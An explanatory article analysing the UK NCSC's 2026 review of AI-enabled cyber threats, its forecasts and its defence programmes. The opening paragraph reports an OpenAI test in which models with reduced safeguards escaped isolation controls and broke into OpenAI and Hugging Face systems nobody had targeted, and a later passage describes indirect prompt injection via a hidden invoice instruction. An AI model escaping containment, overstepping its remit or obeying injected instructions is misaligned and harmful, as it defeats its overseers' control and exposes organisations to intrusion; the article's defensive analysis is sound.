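One of the clearest public examples of AI carrying out an intrusion comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards or find a model without them, but the models clearly have much of the necessary skill.

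The NCSC used stronger language soon after the review. In an NCSC blog post from December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argues that progress in frontier models, the most capable AI models, changes the risks for every organisation.

### What does "highly likely" mean?

In its two main forecasts for 2028, the NCSC says it is "highly likely" that there will be a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure and that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" (quoted by Constantin). It also considers it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier, allowing the same people to do more.

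In British intelligence assessments, these terms stand for ranges of probability set out in a "probability yardstick", which the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, states that it uses the yardstick for every judgement and prediction.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
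| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The NCSC therefore sees a chance of between one in ten and one in five that the ransomware attack will not happen by 2028. The headline of the NCSC's own press release omits this uncertainty and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* has a similar headline, though the article includes the words "highly likely". Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, describes repeated attacks, probably by hostile states. That seems to merge the two forecasts, because a single attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast, which doesn't specify an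 attacker.

An attack using AI-powered malware can be highly likely to happen at least once even if such attacks are rare. Suppose criminals carry out 12 ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028, and each has a 15% chance of involving AI-powered malware. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none involves it is 0.85 to the power of 12, or about 14%. The chance that at least one does is 86%, in the middle of the "highly likely" range, even though about five in six of the attacks would use ordinary malware.

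Whether the forecast comes true also depends on what counts as "AI-powered malware". The term could mean malware that someone wrote with a model's help or, in a narrower and much newer sense, malware that queries a model while it runs and uses the output to choose its next step. The NCSC's analysts wrote in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation", so the forecast would be fairly easy to fulfil under the broader definition.

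The forecast also doesn't require the attack to succeed. If a power company stopped the ransomware before it encrypted anything, the attack would arguably still count. The public might never hear about a failed attack, so outsiders may not be able to check in 2028 whether the forecast came true.

The forecast about states is less surprising. The NCSC had already judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that all types of attacker were using AI to some extent. Routine use by well-funded intelligence services four years later would be a fairly small step.

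More worryingly, Constantin reports that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and highly likely to intend to do so. Even so, a state that breaks into a power network may wait years before doing any damage, as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon may be doing in America.

### Why does Horne expect more incidents within months?

Horne's argument begins with what he calls "tech on the cheap", where organisations put off upgrades to save money and keep running systems that their makers no longer support. In the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse calls the result "technical debt", a backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. He means both the companies that make technology and those that use it.

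AI makes the flaws in that backlog much easier to find. Many old flaws have been harmless in practice because nobody had the time to look for them. If a researcher needs two weeks to search one program by hand, an obscure program that runs pumps in a few dozen waterworks may never be worth the effort. It becomes worth searching if AI can do most of the work in an afternoon. Whitehouse limits his claim to AI used by people with enough skill and knowledge.

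Speed matters too. The NCSC's 2025 assessment said that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Suppose attackers used to need ten days to turn a new patch into a working attack, and AI cuts this to one day:

| Time the company takes to install a patch | Days at risk before | Days at risk with AI |
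|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 30 days | 20 | 29 |
| 60 days | 50 | 59 |

Faster attacks make little difference to the slowest company, which was already at risk most of the time. They matter most to the company that patches within a week, because that used to be fast enough. More flaws make things worse for all three companies, since each has more patches to test and install.

Horne concludes there is a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He says the reason is that attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, not that "AI has invented new ways to attack us".

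The weakest step is the last one, from more flaws to more incidents. Ransomware gangs could already choose from thousands of published flaws, so a shortage of flaws probably wasn't limiting them. They also need people to move through a victim's network, negotiate and launder the money. If a gang has only enough people to handle ten victims a month, doubling the number of flaws won't let it handle more. AI may also remove part of this limit, for example by picking out the most valuable stolen files, as the NCSC expected in its 2024 assessment.

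The timing is also unclear. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and said "The timeline is not years, it is months". Five months later Horne was still speaking of the coming months. The warning may still prove right, since attackers may take a while to adopt new tools, but it gave no end date, so it is hard to prove wrong.

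Horne didn't say which count he expects to rise. For nationally significant incidents, the largest increase on record was 115, in the 2025 review year. An unprecedented rise from 80 incidents in 2026 would therefore mean at least 196 in 2027, slightly fewer than the 204 in 2025. Such a rise could also come partly from how NCSC staff classify cases.

### How have the NCSC's forecasts changed?

The review's forecasts follow two earlier NCSC assessments, from 2024 and 2025. The NCSC has also published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers current trends and the outlook to 2028.

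| | January 2024 assessment | May 2025 assessment | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead to | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Main help to attackers | Phishing and other social engineering | Finding and exploiting flaws | Greater speed, scale and efficiency |
| Criminals | AI likely to add to the global ransomware threat | Use of AI highly likely to increase | No separate forecast for criminals, but AI-powered ransomware against British infrastructure highly likely |
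| States | The most capable are best placed to use AI in advanced operations | Only the most capable can use its full potential | Routine use by China, Russia and others highly likely |

The NCSC has consistently expected AI to improve familiar methods, but its view of malware has changed the most. In 2024 it expected AI to improve organised criminals' malware and exploits only minimally over the next two years. It said the more advanced uses would depend on expertise, money and good training data, which mainly favoured states. Less than three years later, it considers AI-powered ransomware against infrastructure highly likely.

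In 2024, the analysts assumed there would be no major AI breakthrough in the period. They advised keeping that assumption under review, because a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and the discovery of previously unknown flaws. In 2025, they wrote that "technical surprise is likely".

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also called fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, which means a probability of 25–35% on the yardstick. It expected skilled people to stay involved. The break-in at Hugging Face came fairly close to such an attack, although it began in a company's own test rather than with an attacker. The NCSC was right to give a substantial probability to an outcome it considered unlikely.

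The 2024 assessment says that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had managed to use AI effectively. The number of nationally significant incidents is a poor test of this, because attackers' use of AI is only one of many things that affect it. The number jumped in 2025 and fell in 2026, but it is not believable that attackers succeeded in using AI in the first year and stopped in the second. A better test of the assessment's forecast would be how often investigators find AI tools in the cases they examine.

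The NCSC is also concerned about attacks on AI systems. Woollacott reports that the use of AI within critical infrastructure has given attackers more ways into hospitals, airports, power stations and military networks. One method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, if a power station used an AI assistant to sort emails from suppliers and order spare parts, an attacker could send an invoice with a hidden instruction to reply with a list of the station's equipment. A badly designed assistant might follow it. In 2025, the NCSC listed prompt injection among the techniques that already worked.

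### Do defenders have the advantage?

The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or run the systems that attackers want to enter. A bank, for example, can put sensors throughout its network, while an intruder sees only the parts they have reached. The bank can also change the network overnight, so that what the intruder has learned is out of date. And it can define normal behaviour. If it forbids its payroll server to contact computers outside the company, a single outgoing message is enough to raise the alarm.

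AI could strengthen each of these advantages. It can read far more sensor data than a security team can, and a company can run it on source code that outsiders may never see. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced models, including to strengthen systems and detect threats. AISI had recently published research showing that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, were also making rapid progress on realistic attacks.

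The NCSC is optimistic, but it writes that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) began with a similar idea. He described a woman running for a Tube train, whose life takes one course if she catches it and another if she doesn't.

Many organisations don't meet the conditions. A council that rents its software from a supplier can't inspect the code or quickly rebuild the system. Heathrow could not repair the check-in software that failed in September 2025 because Collins Aerospace owned it. In 2025, the NCSC's analysts also saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. They expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't. If they were right, the structural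 advantage belongs mostly to organisations that can afford to use it.

OpenAI is less confident than the NCSC that defenders' advantage will last. It calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". It wants them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get models with the same abilities. The advantage the NCSC describes comes from controlling a network, so it would remain after everyone had the same AI. OpenAI has an interest in urging defenders to buy advanced AI quickly, but its warning fits the NCSC's worry about old systems, because controlling a network gives defenders little advantage if they leave known flaws in it for years.

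### DROMOS and NERV: finding the flaws first

The government has begun using frontier AI to search its own networks for weaknesses. According to Martin's account of the review, the government planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot, then expanded it into live government systems, where the project found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities".

The result is encouraging, but the issues are only described as "potential". Ordinary scanning software can also produce hundreds of warnings about a large network, many of them trivial or wrong. Better measures of success would be how many of the issues were real, how many had been missed by earlier tests, and how many the departments have since fixed. The critical vulnerabilities are the most important finding, and they also suggest that the government has itself been spending too little on technology.

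The next step is the £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV Centre. The NCSC wants it to build on existing projects and use AI to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The Early Warning service already alerts subscribers to signs of an intruder, and NERV could warn organisations about a weakness before anyone has exploited it.

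However, the NCSC can't make the organisation act on the weakness, because it isn't a regulator. Jarnecki wrote in 2025 that the centre was doing what it could within a "limited mandate", and NERV doesn't obviously change that. A water company might learn that a controller at a pumping station has a serious flaw but be unable to replace it until next year's maintenance shutdown. Thousands of such findings could pile up faster than engineers can deal with them. A central record of unrepaired flaws in British infrastructure would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the NCSC would have to protect it well.

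Galbraith (2026) similarly argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of both new programmes "hinges on execution, not just technology".

### Cyber Shield: AI agents as guards

The other programme, Cyber Shield, will have £60 million for its first phase, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a chapter of the review, describes the programme as one to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". The NCSC will provide a shared platform and information about threats. Security companies and open-source developers will build AI agents that work inside organisations across the country.

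The main argument for using AI agents for cyber defence is speed. If an attacker's software can move from the first infected laptop to the backup servers in ten minutes, a security team that reads its alerts every morning will be too late. An agent could cut off the laptop within seconds.

An agent that acts this quickly can also do damage by mistake. Suppose one checks a million actions a day at a hospital trust and wrongly blocks one in 100,000. It would block ten legitimate actions a day, and one of them could be a doctor opening an urgent scan. Across 500 similar organisations, agents would make 5,000 wrong decisions a day. Requiring staff to approve each block would prevent some of these errors but lose much of the speed. A sensible compromise might be to let agents isolate an office laptop automatically but require a person's approval before they touch a ventilator or a power station's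 controls.

A shared platform also carries risk, because an attacker who compromised it might be able to reach many organisations at once or stop their agents from detecting an intrusion. Prompt injection could also be a problem, since an agent has to read emails, files and web traffic that attackers may have written. The programme will need to limit what each agent can do and keep the ability to switch them all off.

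The two programmes together cost £130 million. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, describes the money as part of a larger set of AI measures that the government announced in October 2026. A minister said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Such reliance will be hard to avoid, because most leading AI models are American. Cyber Shield could reduce it somewhat if British companies build the agents, even if those agents use foreign models.

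£130 million is less than 1% of the estimated £14.7 billion annual cost of malicious cyber activity. If that estimate is roughly right, the programmes would pay for themselves by cutting that cost by 1% for one year. That seems achievable but would be very hard to prove, because nobody can measure the annual cost to within 1%.

### Should software makers pay for insecure products?

AI defences can find flaws, but they give companies little reason to stop selling flawed products. Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so were insufficient. That year, the NCSC publicly called for a "strategic policy agenda" after efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled.

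In its autumn 2026 budget the government said it would consult on whether to hold technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. To see the economic case for liability, suppose a company could remove a class of flaws from its product for £2 million, and leaving them in would cost its customers £20 million. Society gains if the company removes the flaws. But if the customers bear the whole loss and can't judge the product's security before they buy, the company saves £2 million by doing nothing. Liability would make it pay at least part of the £20 million.

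The first difficulty is deciding who caused a breach. If the maker patched a flaw in March and criminals used it in May against a customer who had not installed the patch, the maker and the customer might share the blame. If the criminals got in with a stolen password, the product may have had little to do with the breach. Judges would also need a standard for "insecure", because no large program is free of flaws and AI is now finding more of them every month. A company that follows good practice could still ship a flaw that nobody knew how to find at the time.

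Open-source software is a harder case because volunteers write much of it and give it away, and many would stop if a bank could sue them over an error. A law could place the duty on companies that sell products containing the free code. It could also protect makers that follow a recognised standard and repair flaws promptly, which would reward the behaviour the government wants without requiring perfection.

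Liability for new products would do little about the old systems at the centre of Horne's argument. The supplier of a factory's fifteen-year-old controller may no longer exist, and the factory's own managers chose not to replace the machine. Horne addressed such managers in his launch speech, warning that executives who don't act will have to explain themselves to investors, staff and customers when "food isn't on shelves" or "lights aren't on". He expects incidents to rise within months, but the government has so far promised only a consultation, so any new legal duty is probably years away.

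### What do the critics in Parliament say?

A House of Lords committee has strongly criticised the government's preparations. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that many MPs are worried too. In a survey by the security company NCC Group, 51% said Britain was failing to keep up with growing cyber risks, and 47% thought it was badly unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure.

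The survey is better evidence of political concern than of how well prepared the country is. Most MPs have no special knowledge of power networks or hospital systems, and NCC Group, which sells security services, benefits when politicians worry. The percentages are also less precise than they look. Surveys of MPs often have about 100 respondents. A random sample of that size from 650 MPs would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so neither figure would differ clearly from half.

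Recent events abroad may have influenced the answers. Kelly notes that the findings followed attacks on European supermarket chains, in which intruders changed refrigeration temperatures and spoiled food. Attackers also disrupted a French blood bank provider. NCC Group argues that such incidents raise questions about how Britain would respond to similar attacks.

The government's best answer to the charge of complacency is its list of measures: £130 million for NERV and Cyber Shield, the liability consultation, the promised National Cyber Action Plan, and a bill that would require more organisations to report incidents quickly. But most of it was still a plan or a bill when the review came out, and DROMOS was the main AI project that had already produced results. The critics' stronger complaint is about pace. In 2025, Jarnecki questioned whether the UK's strategy was working fast enough,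 and that question is more pressing now that the NCSC itself forecasts trouble within months.
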